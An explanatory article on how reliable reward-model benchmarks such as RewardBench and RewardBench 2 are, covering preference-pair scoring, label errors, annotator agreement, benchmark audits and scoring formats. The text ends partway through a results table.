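# How reliable are reward-model benchmarks? RewardBench, its successors and its multimodal extensions

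## What does a reward-model benchmark measure?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an answer to a prompt. Companies train chatbots partly on human judgements of which answers are good, but people cannot rate every answer that such training produces. Developers therefore train a reward model on a limited set of human comparisons and use its scores to steer or select the outputs of another model. A chatbot trained on these scores learns to write whatever scores well, so the reward model's mistakes carry over to the chatbot.

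A reward-model benchmark is a fixed test for models that score answers. It is usually made up of preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers, one labelled better ("chosen") and one labelled worse ("rejected"). The model's result is its pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which it scores the chosen answer higher. Guessing gives 50%. The first benchmark of this kind was RewardBench, which the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (Ai2) released in March 2024. Later benchmarks for text and images mostly build on the same idea.

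### Training on preference pairs

The standard reward model begins as an ordinary language model. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it, developers attach a small extra layer that turns the model's internal representation of a prompt and answer into one number. The training data are preference pairs, and a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the pairs to the numbers. If the model gives the chosen answer the score $r_c$ and the rejected answer the score $r_r$, the probability that a rater prefers the chosen one is

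$$P(\text{chosen} > \text{rejected}) = \frac{e^{r_c}}{e^{r_c} + e^{r_r}} = \sigma(r_c - r_r), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Training adjusts the model so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. In practice it minimises, averaged over all pairs, the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r) = \log\left(1 + e^{\,r_r - r_c}\right).$$

Suppose the model scores the chosen answer 2.0 and the rejected answer 1.0. The difference is 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the probability would fall to 0.27 and the loss would rise to 1.31, so training would push the scores harder towards the right order. At a difference of 3, the probability is 0.95 and the loss is only 0.05. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probability and loss as 2 and 1, because the formula uses only the difference. A score of 2.0 therefore has no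 meaning by itself, and the loss does not make scores comparable between prompts.

Giving each answer a single score also assumes that preferences are consistent enough for numbers to represent them. *Lecture 8*, published with Lambert's book, lists reasons to doubt this: people's preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing and can be circular. If a rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a model that gives each answer one score must get at least one of the three pairs wrong.

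### What developers do with the scores

The main use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model in training, which researchers call the policy, writes answers to a set of prompts. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The cycle then repeats with the changed policy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the goal as maximising

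$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \lambda \cdot \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right),$$

averaged over the training prompts. Here $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The second term is a penalty that grows as the policy $\pi$ moves away from its starting version $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\lambda$ sets how heavy the penalty is. It is there to preserve abilities that the policy acquired earlier.

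Best-of-N sampling doesn't require training the policy. The policy generates N answers to the same prompt, and the system keeps the one the reward model scores highest. If four answers score 0.2, 1.4, −0.6 and 0.9, the user receives the second. Dividing all four scores by a hundred wouldn't change the choice, because best-of-N depends only on which score is highest. RLHF also depends on the distances between scores.

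### Scalar reward models and generative judges

The model described so far is a scalar reward model, which gives each answer a single number, separately from the other answers. A generative judge is a language model, or a vision-language model that also takes images as input, prompted to compare or rate answers in text. Its output may be a statement such as "Response 1 is better than Response 2" or a mark out of five with reasons. The word "judge" covers both kinds where the difference does not matter. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, separates pointwise scoring, where a judge rates each answer independently, from pairwise scoring, where it sees two answers and picks one. Only a judge that sees both answers together can favour one because it comes first, so a scalar reward model cannot make this error.

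Many entries in the early RewardBench tables were chatbots trained by direct preference optimization (DPO), rather than dedicated scorers or prompted judges. DPO trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The chatbot still provides an implicit score for an answer, which is the probability it assigns to that answer divided by the probability its starting version assigns. RewardBench compares this ratio for the chosen and rejected answers.

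Recent judges combine absolute scores with rankings. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a generative judge that writes two absolute helpfulness scores and a forced ranking. In training, it earns 4 points for the correct ranking and loses half a point when its scores and ranking contradict each other. The developers evaluate it on RM-Bench, another test with preference pairs, using pairwise comparisons, and caution that the results are not directly comparable with those of scalar reward models. Judging two answers together is a different task from scoring each one separately.

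### The first RewardBench

Ai2 announced *RewardBench* on 20 March 2024 as the first benchmark and leaderboard for reward models used in RLHF. A rival benchmark, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), confirms that RewardBench was its only predecessor. Before RewardBench, developers tested reward models on data held back from earlier RLHF projects. According to Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, accuracy on those sets has a ceiling of 60 to 70% because the human annotators disagreed with one another. Lambert and colleagues instead collected pairs in which one answer is better for a reason that a person can check, such as a bug or a false statement in the other. Each item has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, and the reward model scores a win if it rates the chosen answer higher.

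The Chat section pairs answers from strong models with answers from weak ones. In its easiest subset, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen answers and Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model, wrote the rejected ones. Other Chat items come from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations scored by GPT-4. They pair an answer scored 10 with one scored 1, or an answer scored 9 with one scored between 2 and 5. Chat Hard uses MT-Bench pairs with closer scores (7 or 8 against 5 or 6) and adds trick questions from LLMBar, a collection designed to fool generative judges. In many of these questions, the rejected answer is well written but answers a slightly different instruction.

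In most Safety items, the chosen answer refuses a dangerous or offensive request and the rejected answer complies. In 250 items from a collection called XSTest, the prompt contains an alarming word but the request is harmless, so the chosen answer helps and the rejected answer refuses. Reasoning consists of 447 mathematics problems and 984 programming items, 164 in each of six languages. Each mathematics problem has a reference solution and a faulty solution from a model. Each programming item has a correct program and a buggy one, which often differ by one or two tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

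The four sections hold 2,985 items by the sum of their subset counts, although an appendix to the paper gives 2,958. The team checked the pairs by hand or took them from collections that others had already checked. They conceded that the format of some items, for example in Reasoning, might give away the answer regardless of quality.

A fifth section, Prior Sets, reuses about 17,200 pairs from four older human-preference test sets, including Anthropic's helpfulness data and OpenAI's summary data. Lambert and colleagues gave it half weight because its data are noisy and its tasks are loosely defined. The four sets count equally within the section, although the largest has 9,000 pairs and the smallest 221. Mathematics and programming also count equally within the Reasoning section, despite having different numbers of items. In the other three sections, every item has the same weight.

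The leader in the version of June 2024 was ArmoRM, a reward model with eight billion parameters built on Meta's Llama 3.

| Section | Items | ArmoRM's accuracy (%) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 96.9 | 1 |
| Chat Hard | 456 | 76.8 | 1 |
| Safety | 740 | 92.2 | 1 |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | 97.3 | 1 |
| Prior Sets | about 17,200 | 74.3 | 0.5 |

Its total is the weighted average:

$$\frac{96.9 + 76.8 + 92.2 + 97.3 + 0.5 \times 74.3}{4.5} = 89.0.$$

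Not every published RewardBench total follows this rule. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) averages the four main sections and drops Prior Sets, and *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which still reports the first RewardBench, also lists only those four. ArmoRM would score 90.8 on that average. The original table itself mixes the two methods. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best generative judge there, has 88.1 points, but this is a four-section average because it has no Prior Sets result. Over the same four sections, it trails ArmoRM by 2.7 points, compared with 0.9 in the published totals.

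The Safety column also seems to contain an error. Weighted by the paper's stated item counts, ArmoRM's results on the five Safety subsets average 90.5. The average matches the published 92.2 only if the weights of the 250 harmless and 154 harmful XSTest prompts are swapped, and the same swap reproduces the published figures for several other models. With the correction, ArmoRM's total would be 88.6. The change is small for ArmoRM, the leader, but larger for models whose accuracy differs widely between the two kinds of prompt.

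These results are now out of date. In March 2024 the leaderboard covered just over 30 models, with Starling-RM-34B first. By June it covered more than 80, and Starling had dropped to fifth among the open models. Ai2's successor benchmark is harder. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports scores about 20 points lower on average than on the original.

### What the total leaves out

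Pairwise accuracy records which answer scored higher but not by how much. A judge that scores the chosen answer 2.0 and the rejected one 1.99 gets the same credit as a judge that scores them 2.0 and −3.0. *WildReward* (2026) treats this margin as a measure of confidence and finds that, on RM-Bench, it reliably separates certain verdicts from uncertain ones. A judge is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

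*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports both accuracy and calibration error on RewardBench. An untuned language model had an accuracy of 69.6% and a calibration error of 26.7%, while the best trained version had 90.9% and 5.2%. Accuracy and calibration improved together, but three related models are weak evidence that they generally do. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) finds an imperfect link between the two across the models on RewardBench 2, so a judge can do well on one measure and less well on the other.

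In RLHF, the margins between a reward model's scores can affect how fast training works. Razin and colleagues treated ArmoRM's scores as the true reward and made a perfectly accurate copy, which kept all answers in the same order but with smaller gaps between their scores. When they trained a language model on this copy, the true reward rose more slowly than with less accurate reward models. The five reward models they had trained for comparison ranked only 59 to 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly. When all the probable answers score nearly the same, the training algorithm has little basis for favoring one over another. The experiment used simulated preferences and a policy of only 2.8 billion parameters, so it demonstrates the mechanism but not how often it matters in large systems. The problem does not arise in best-of-N sampling, where the same paper proves that a perfectly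 accurate reward model is always optimal.

The benchmark score also doesn't measure stability. Lambert and colleagues published no error bars, reasoning that a judge run without random sampling varies little. This is reasonable for scalar reward models but less safe for a generative judge, whose verdict may depend on the order of the answers or the wording of the instruction even without random sampling.

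The total also doesn't distinguish minor errors from serious ones. Two DPO models in the June 2024 tables, Zephyr-7B-alpha and Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, have almost the same published Safety score, 74.3 and 74.8. Zephyr preferred the refusal for only 48 of 100 dangerous requests but handled 97% of the harmless XSTest questions correctly. Qwen was right on 87 of the 100 dangerous requests but only 39% of the harmless questions. Used as a reward model, Zephyr would tend to teach a chatbot to help with dangerous requests, while Qwen would tend to teach it to refuse ordinary ones. Which is worse depends on the product. The scores are close only because of how the subsets are weighted. Weighting them by the stated item counts gives Zephyr 76.6 and Qwen 69.2.

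### Three questions in one figure

People who cite a benchmark score as evidence that a judge is reliable may mean that the judge is consistent, that it agrees with people, or that using it gives good results. A judge can have one of these properties without the others, so each needs its own test.

A judge is consistent if it gives the same verdict when only irrelevant things change, such as the order of the answers, the run or the wording of the instruction. Consistency can be measured without labels, by repeating the comparison, but a consistent judge can still be wrong. For example, suppose a judge that always picks the longer answer is comparing two answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" It will prefer "The capital of Australia is Sydney, the country's largest city" to "Canberra" in either order, on every run and however the instruction is phrased, so it is 100% consistent on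 this item despite always being wrong.

Something similar happened in RewardBench, where a small scalar reward model from the OpenAssistant project rated the correct program above the buggy one in all 164 Python items but in only one of the 164 C++ items. Running the model again would have produced nearly the same scores. A result this lopsided suggests that some surface difference between the programs decided the outcome.

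Judges with the same accuracy can differ in how consistent their verdicts are. Suppose a generative judge sees every pair in both orders and the two results are averaged. A pair on which its verdict changes with the order counts as one half, because the judge is right in one order and wrong in the other. An accuracy of 80% can therefore come from a judge that is right in both orders on 80% of pairs and wrong in both on 20%, or from one that is right in both orders on 60% and changes its verdict on the other 40%. More repetitions would not correct the first judge's errors, which are systematic. Comparing the second judge's verdicts in both orders would reveal which pairs it judges inconsistently.

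Human agreement is how often a judge's verdict matches that of human annotators. RewardBench measures this only indirectly. Lambert and colleagues say that they lacked human preference data for most subsets, so they obtained the pairs semi-automatically and then checked them by hand. In the Chat section, the label often rests on the general reputation of the model that wrote the answer. High accuracy there shows that a judge recognises differences the benchmark's makers considered clear, but people may still disagree about less obvious pairs. On OpenAI's summaries, where the labels are human preferences, ArmoRM matched 65.0% of the labels and the OpenAssistant model that failed on C++ matched 76.7%. Interpreting either number requires knowing how often two people agree on the same summaries.

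A benchmark has predictive value if reward models that score higher on it also give better results in use. Testing this takes more than a set of stored answers. Someone has to use several reward models to train a model or select outputs, measure the quality of the outputs, and compare the resulting ranking with the benchmark's. Ai2 left this test to future work in its announcement of RewardBench. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after RLHF. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues report a strong positive correlation between scores and performance in use.

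## Who decides which answer is better, and how often are the labels wrong?

Pairwise accuracy measures how often a judge agrees with the benchmark's labels, so when a label is wrong, a judge loses a point for picking the better answer. Some labels are clearly wrong, for example when the chosen answer is the one with the false statement, or when the program marked as buggy works. Others reflect a matter of taste, such as whether a short answer is better than a detailed one, and a different annotator could have chosen the other answer without making a mistake. Both kinds show up in the data as disagreement, but correcting the label helps only with the first.

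### Where the labels come from

Crowd votes record what chatbot users prefer. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, for example, draws on 16,038 votes from 6,120 people. Such votes cover realistic questions, but nothing ensures that voters check the facts. On the hard prompts in that collection, a baseline that picks the longer answer matches 59.8% of the votes, almost as many as ArmoRM (60.6%). The same baseline averages only 46% on questions with a checkable answer.

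Paid experts are slower and more expensive. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had three to five people compare each pair on a six-step scale and justify their choice in a sentence or two. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science questions and work experience as software engineers to judge code. Experts can catch errors that a casual voter would miss, but they do not always agree on what a good answer is. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of safety testing in mental health, attributes the experts' disagreement to the frameworks and norms they apply rather than to demographic differences.

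In mathematics and programming, a reference answer or unit tests (small programs that run the code and compare its output with the expected result) can replace human opinion. These checks establish whether the final answer is right, but not whether the explanation is clear, and most chatbot requests have no such check. A checking program also tests only what its author specified. If a prompt asks for a useful summary in three bullet points, a program that counts the bullet points will accept three useless ones.

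Another method is to damage a good answer, for instance by having a language model insert a factual error. The benchmark's makers then know what is wrong with the rejected answer, but they still have to assume that the original was sound and that the inserted error outweighs every other difference between the two. LMArena also objects that such pairs are unlike the answers a reward model scores during RLHF, which contain the policy's own mistakes.

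Language models are the cheapest labellers and can apply the same written criteria to any number of pairs, but their errors and preferences end up in the labels. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4, which labelled several popular training sets, scores only 86.0% on RewardBench and tends to prefer its own answers.

### How often do people disagree?

Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling of older test sets at 60 to 70%, citing *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). That paper repeats two earlier findings, that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the company's crowd workers about 63% of the time and that OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

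These figures measure how often two people agree, and a judge can match a person more often than that. Suppose a share $m$ of annotators prefers the more popular answer in a pair. A judge that always picks the popular answer matches a randomly drawn annotator with probability $m$. Two randomly drawn annotators agree with probability $m^2 + (1-m)^2$, which is never higher than $m$. If 75.5% of annotators prefer the popular answer on every pair, two of them agree 63% of the time, but the judge can match an annotator 75.5% of the time. If annotators are instead unanimous on 26% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, two of them also agree 63% of the time, and no judge can match an annotator more often than that.

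If all the annotators come from the same pool, 63% agreement is therefore compatible with any ceiling from 63 to 75.5%, and 72.6% agreement with any ceiling up to 83.6%. The OpenAssistant model's 76.7% on OpenAI's summaries is already above the stated range of 60 to 70%. That range is better read as a warning about noisy labels than as a fixed limit.

Raw agreement also includes agreement by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

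$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. If two raters agree on 70% of pairs and chance gives 50%, kappa is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. A value of 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Scott's pi uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. Suppose one rater picks the first answer 70% of the time and the other 50%. Kappa uses each rater's own rate, so chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.50. Pi uses their average rate of 60% for both, which gives 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If the raters agree on 70% of answers, kappa is 0.4 and pi is 0.375. Correcting for chance matters most when one verdict is much more common than the other. If two raters each call 90% of answers safe, they agree 82% of the time by chance, and a raw agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17. Neither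 statistic measures whether the raters are right, since two people with the same misconception can agree and both be wrong.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines two datasets that include every annotator's verdict. MultiPref has four annotators for each of about 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2 has three to five for each of about 12,000. The paper counts a pair as contested if annotators preferred different answers, leaving out pairs on which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. Annotators contested 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Kappa, weighted to penalise large disagreements more heavily, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

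The researchers then sorted contested pairs by cause, allowing several causes for one pair. Preferences about answer length contributed to the disagreement in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Unclear prompts contributed in 20% and 22%, and errors in the answers in 14% and 24%. Most of the disagreement was therefore about taste or what the user wanted. The sorting also required judgement. When three of the researchers classified 50 new pairs from each collection, their agreement (kappa) was just under 0.6.

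Annotators can also differ for reasons other than taste. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on survey research to separate stable preferences from answers given by people who have no opinion, preferences made up on the spot, and faults in the question. Asking the same person the same question twice helps to tell these apart, but it doesn't catch everything. For example, someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will answer consistently, even if other annotators interpret the word differently.

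Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from two existing collections of human ratings, and the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. This shows that a majority label can depend heavily on who took part. The figure is not the share of labels that were wrong, because removing annotators at random would also change some close votes.

The two answers in a pair may also be equally good. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants which answers were acceptable instead of which was best. Each of the 107 prompts, mostly on value-laden topics, had three answers and three raters. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers each won a majority, and Chua and colleagues argue that a single label hides this wider agreement. But the participants accepted 65% of all answers, and raters who accepted answers at random at that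 rate would produce a figure of about 80%. The result shows that people often find several answers acceptable, but it doesn't show that they agree on which ones or that the acceptable answers are equally good.

### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose that a judge picks the better answer with probability $a$, and that a share $e$ of the labels is wrong at random. The judge gets credit when it and the label are both right. It also gets credit when both are wrong, because a pair has only one worse answer. Its measured accuracy is

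$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + (1-2e)\,a.$$

If 10% of labels are wrong, a perfect judge scores 90%, a 95% accurate judge scores 86% and a 90% accurate judge scores 82%. Wrong labels multiply the gap between judges by $1-2e$, where $e$ is the share of labels that are wrong. A real difference of five points becomes four with 10% wrong labels, 2.5 with 25% and zero with 50%. When there are only two answers, a judge that picks the worse one still gets credit if the label is also wrong. This happens less often in RewardBench 2, which offers four answers per prompt, because the judge's choice and the label may be different wrong answers.

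The formula assumes that the judge's errors are independent of the labeller's. When they make the same mistakes, wrong labels raise the judge's score. Suppose ten of 100 pairs are mislabelled, and a judge is right on 81 of the 90 correctly labelled pairs. If it repeats the labeller's mistake on the other ten, it scores 91%, although it picked the better answer only 81 times. A perfect judge would score lower, at 90%. This can happen when the judge and labeller are language models with similar training, or when both favour long, fluent answers.

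### Audits of the labels

The broadest audit so far is by Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*. They ran 114 models on four preference benchmarks and three multiple-choice exams, and looked for items on which better models were less likely to match the label. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, describes the probability that a model of ability $\theta$ matches the label by a curve:

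$$P = c + (d - c)\,\sigma\big(k(\theta - b)\big).$$

Here $b$ is the item's difficulty, $k$ is the steepness of the curve, $c$ is the curve's value for very weak models and $d$ is its value for very strong ones. Land and Bikel fitted the curve to each item twice, once with $d = 1$ and once with $d = 0$. If $d = 0$ fitted the answers better, stronger models agreed with the label less often, so Land and Bikel flagged the item as probably mislabelled.

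They flagged 874 of 19,164 items, or 5%. Their counts work out to 6.6% for the preference benchmarks and only 0.5% for the exams. Among the preference benchmarks, the share is 4% for RewardBench, 6.5% for RM-Bench, 9% for JudgeBench (a test for generative judges) and 10% for RewardBench 2. These percentages leave out items on which all the generative models gave the same answer, which usually matched the label.

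| Part of benchmark | Basis of the label | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Reasoning | Unit tests; reference solutions | under 1% |
| RewardBench, Chat | Reputation of the models or earlier ratings, checked by hand | 13% |
| RewardBench 2, Factuality | Agreement of two language models | 10% |
| RewardBench 2, Precise Instruction Following | Checking programs | 21% |
| JudgeBench, Knowledge | Answer key of an existing exam | 14% |
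| RM-Bench, Code | Unit tests | 10–12% |
| RM-Bench, Chat Easy and Normal | Errors inserted into a good answer | 13–15% |
| RM-Bench, Chat Hard | Errors inserted into a good answer | 32% |

The type of label alone does not explain the differences in error rates, since labels based on unit tests account for both one of the lowest shares of errors and the 10 to 12% in RM-Bench. Land and Bikel trace many errors to rules that check only one property of an answer, and others to mistakes copied from older data sets. According to the chosen answer in one pair based on MT-Bench, women are expected to take the lead in business meetings in Japan, while the rejected answer gives ordinary advice on etiquette.

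In some pairs, neither answer is better. One RM-Bench item compares two Go functions that filter a list with the same loop. In another, the user asks how to beat his wife at checkers, and both the chosen and the rejected answer refuse to help with domestic violence.

To check the flags, Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 assess the reasons other models gave for and against each label. It classified 81% of the flagged items as wrong or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. There are so many more unflagged items that this 3% comes to roughly 550, compared with about 700 among the flagged items.

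This method can mislead when strong models make the same mistake. The audit also flagged six of 165 questions from GPQA, a science exam whose answers two independent experts had confirmed. The 32% in RM-Bench's Chat Hard needs particular care because a deliberately short chosen answer there competes with a detailed rejected one containing an error. Land and Bikel think the brevity can be a worse fault than the error. However, the strong models may all favor detail too much, in which case the label would be right and the models wrong. The models' answers alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

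The audit also found a possible case of shared errors. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a reward model with a high RewardBench 2 score, agreed with 78% of the labels flagged in the preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for other reward models. If a tenth of a benchmark's labels were wrong, a difference of that size would raise the model's score by four points relative to the others. Land and Bikel could not determine whether the higher agreement came from overlapping training data or from tuning towards the benchmark.

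In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) audited Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, part of which RewardBench reuses in Prior Sets. They measured how a language model's confidence in each label changed after it was shown similar labeled pairs, and used this to pick out the 450 most unusual of 8,552 test pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each of the 450 with the similar pair that contradicted it most, and confirmed 191 errors.

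Two more models, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8, then judged the same cases. Any two of the three models agreed on 60 to 68% of them. At least two models confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed 38, so the number of "wrong" labels varies fivefold depending on how many models must agree. Gemini also found fault with 18.4% of randomly chosen pairs, which suggests either that there are many more errors outside the flagged group or that Gemini is a strict judge. Correcting or removing the 191 errors raised one already trained model's score from 68.45% to 69.18%.

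Older evidence on the same data supports this. In *Secrets of RLHF*, Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the training part, and on about 25% of the pairs the models on average still scored the rejected answer higher. On separate validation pairs, GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the labels that the ten models supported most strongly and with 16.4% of those they opposed most strongly. Labels that models oppose this consistently are good candidates for review, but these checks rely on models' judgments, and people and models may simply differ on some of the pairs.

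### Should benchmarks drop contested pairs?

Many developers keep only pairs on which annotators agree. This clearly helps in training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to pick up irrelevant cues such as text format, while verified data with clear guidelines improved their scores. The case for filtering is even stronger for benchmarks. Noise in training data can average out over many examples, but a benchmark treats every label as the truth, even when neither answer is better and a judge's choice can't be right or wrong.

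Agreement measured after filtering is a poor guide to how clear the original cases were, though. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues kept the three closest verdicts for each pair and dropped the pair if even these were far apart. They report a weighted kappa of 0.89, and 0.878 for an earlier collection, HelpSteer2-Preference, which had been filtered similarly. Zhang and colleagues' figure of 0.389 for HelpSteer2 includes the disagreements. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues derived preferences from separate ratings of each answer, but filtering alone can produce a large rise. If five people toss coins to choose between two answers, at least three of them always match, so the three closest votes are unanimous even though they are random. With six steps on the scale, the effect is weaker, but filtering still raises the measured agreement.

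Filtering by agreement also misses errors that the judges share. RewardBench 2 kept Factuality items only when two language models agreed on the label, and the audit still flagged 10% of those items.

The main drawback of filtering out contested pairs is that the test no longer resembles real use. Suppose a judge is right on 95% of clear pairs but matches a user's preference on only 55% of contested ones. If 39% of pairs are contested, as in MultiPref, the judge will match users on 79% of all pairs but score 95% on a filtered benchmark. The filtered score fairly measures how well the judge spots clear differences, but it overstates how often users will agree with it.

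A filtered benchmark also cannot show whether a judge can distinguish contested pairs from clear ones. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models often preferred one answer as strongly in contested pairs as in clear ones. Where most annotators had called a tie, one large Skywork model still gave its preferred answer an average 76% chance of being better, compared with 84% where annotators agreed on a winner. In RLHF, such a model pushes the policy towards one side when users are divided. Generative judges also penalised chatbots for asking what an unclear prompt meant, even though people disagreed about whether that was the better response.

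Benchmarks could avoid most of these problems by keeping the contested pairs in a separate part of the benchmark, along with the individual votes. Accuracy could then be measured on the clear pairs, while the contested ones would test whether a judge's confidence falls when people disagree. This is feasible for scalar models too. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of scores instead of a single one, and these were better at telling contested pairs from clear ones. The area under the ROC curve rose by 0.16, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

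## How do format, weighting and sample size change a judge's score?

The same judge can get very different scores even when every label is correct. Its score depends on how many wrong answers it has to beat, how the benchmark averages its parts, how many items each part contains and how the tester runs the judge. RewardBench 2 (Malik et al., ICLR 2026) shows all four effects.

### How Ai2 built RewardBench 2

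The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% are unpublished prompts that people wrote to chatbots and agreed to share through a project called WildChat. Malik and colleagues wanted prompts that don't appear in the tests developers use for finished chatbots, and they found no overlap with twenty such tests. Each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, except in the Ties domain, which has its own rules.

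The 475 Factuality items contain both natural errors and subtle ones that models were told to make. GPT-4o first sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer in each set of four, and the team discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed. Reward models did worst when all the wrong answers contained natural errors.

Each of the 160 prompts in Precise Instruction Following includes an extra rule, such as answering without the letter u, and a program checks whether each answer follows it. All four answers to a prompt come from the same model, so no one has to decide whether a good answer that breaks the rule is worse than a poor one that follows it.

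For the 183 Math items, the team sampled many solutions and used the most common result as the reference. A small language model then compared the solutions with this reference. People checked every item afterward because such comparisons often fail on units and rounding.

The 450 Safety prompts come from CoCoNot, a collection about when chatbots should decline a request. GPT-4o graded the answers against written criteria, and people checked them all. Each item pairs one answer that declines, at least in part, with three that comply. By this description, a judge that always preferred refusals would score close to 100%. The first RewardBench included harmless XSTest prompts, which such a judge would get wrong.

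In the 495 Focus items, the wrong answers respond to a slightly different question. In one item, a user asked for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and the three wrong answers discuss postwar diplomacy, environmental damage and public opinion. The team checked this method but not every item.

### One right answer among four

A judge earns the point only if it ranks the right answer above all three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25% instead of the 50% it would score on pairs. If the three comparisons were independent, a judge with a pairwise accuracy of $p$ would score $p^3$. A pairwise accuracy of 95% would then give a score of 86%, and 90% would give 73%.

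In practice, the three comparisons are not independent because they share the same right answer. If a reward model scores that answer unusually low, the answer will probably lose to several wrong ones at once. A judge that scores answers at random gets half of all pairs right. If the comparisons were independent, it would rank the right answer above all three wrong ones 0.5³ = 12.5% of the time, but it does so 25% of the time because each of the four answers is equally likely to come first.

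At a pairwise accuracy of 90%, the score can range from 70%, if the judge never gets more than one comparison wrong on the same prompt, to 90%, if every prompt with an error has all three comparisons wrong. If the scores the judge gives to right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with the same spread, and each is drawn independently, a pairwise accuracy of 90% becomes a score of 78%, and 95% becomes 88%. Errors overlap even more if some prompts are much harder than others.

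Malik and colleagues tested 17 of their own reward models on both benchmarks, and scores fell by an average of 20.2 points. One model fell from 88.9% to 72.6%, close to the 70.3% predicted by cubing its first score. Another fell from 78.8% to 60.0%, far above the predicted 48.9%, as one would expect if its errors overlap. The calculation is rough because the two benchmarks use different prompts and average their sections differently.

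The four-answer format cannot explain the whole drop. Five domains use it, but the reward model QRM-Gemma-2-27B scores 95.4% on Focus and 37.2% on Precise Instruction Following. That difference must come from the items, either because the instruction-following items are harder or because many of their labels are wrong, as Land and Bikel's audit suggests. Scoring each right answer against one wrong answer at a time, on the same prompts, would separate the effect of the format from the effect of the items.

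### How the Ties score works

Some questions have many right answers. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven, and a judge has no good reason to score "red" far above "green". The 102 Ties prompts test whether a judge gives right answers similar scores and ranks them all above the wrong ones.

Let $c_{\min}$ and $c_{\max}$ be the lowest and highest scores among the right answers to a prompt, and $w_{\max}$ the highest score among the wrong ones. The first condition is accuracy:

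$$c_{\min} > w_{\max}.$$

The second compares two gaps:

$$c_{\min} - w_{\max} > c_{\max} - c_{\min}.$$

Malik and colleagues state the second condition in words, and the formula is the natural reading of their description. The domain score is a weighted combination of the two, but the paper does not give the weights.

Suppose a judge scores "red" 3.0, "green" 2.6 and "brown" 1.0. The gap between the lowest-scoring right answer and the wrong one is 1.6, and the spread among the right answers is 0.4, so the judge meets both conditions. If "green" scored only 1.2, every right answer would still beat "brown", but the gap would be 0.2 and the spread 1.8. A policy trained on those scores would gain more reward by switching from "green" to "red" than from "brown" to "green".

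Because of the second condition, Ties is the only domain where the size of score differences matters. The condition also affects coarse and fine scoring differently. A generative judge that rates answers from 1 to 10 may give all seven colours a 9. The spread is then zero, and any lower mark for "brown" meets both conditions. A scalar reward model almost never gives two answers exactly the same score, so its gap between right and wrong answers has to exceed a positive spread.

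### The leading scores and their weights

The table lists the top five models in Malik and colleagues' results, plus QRM-Gemma-2-27B, which came eighth. The official total is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, while the last column weights each domain by its number of items.

| Model | Focus | Factuality | Safety | Math | Precise IF | Ties | Official average | Weighted by items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
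| *Number of items* | *495* | *475* | *450* | *183* | *160* | *102* | | |
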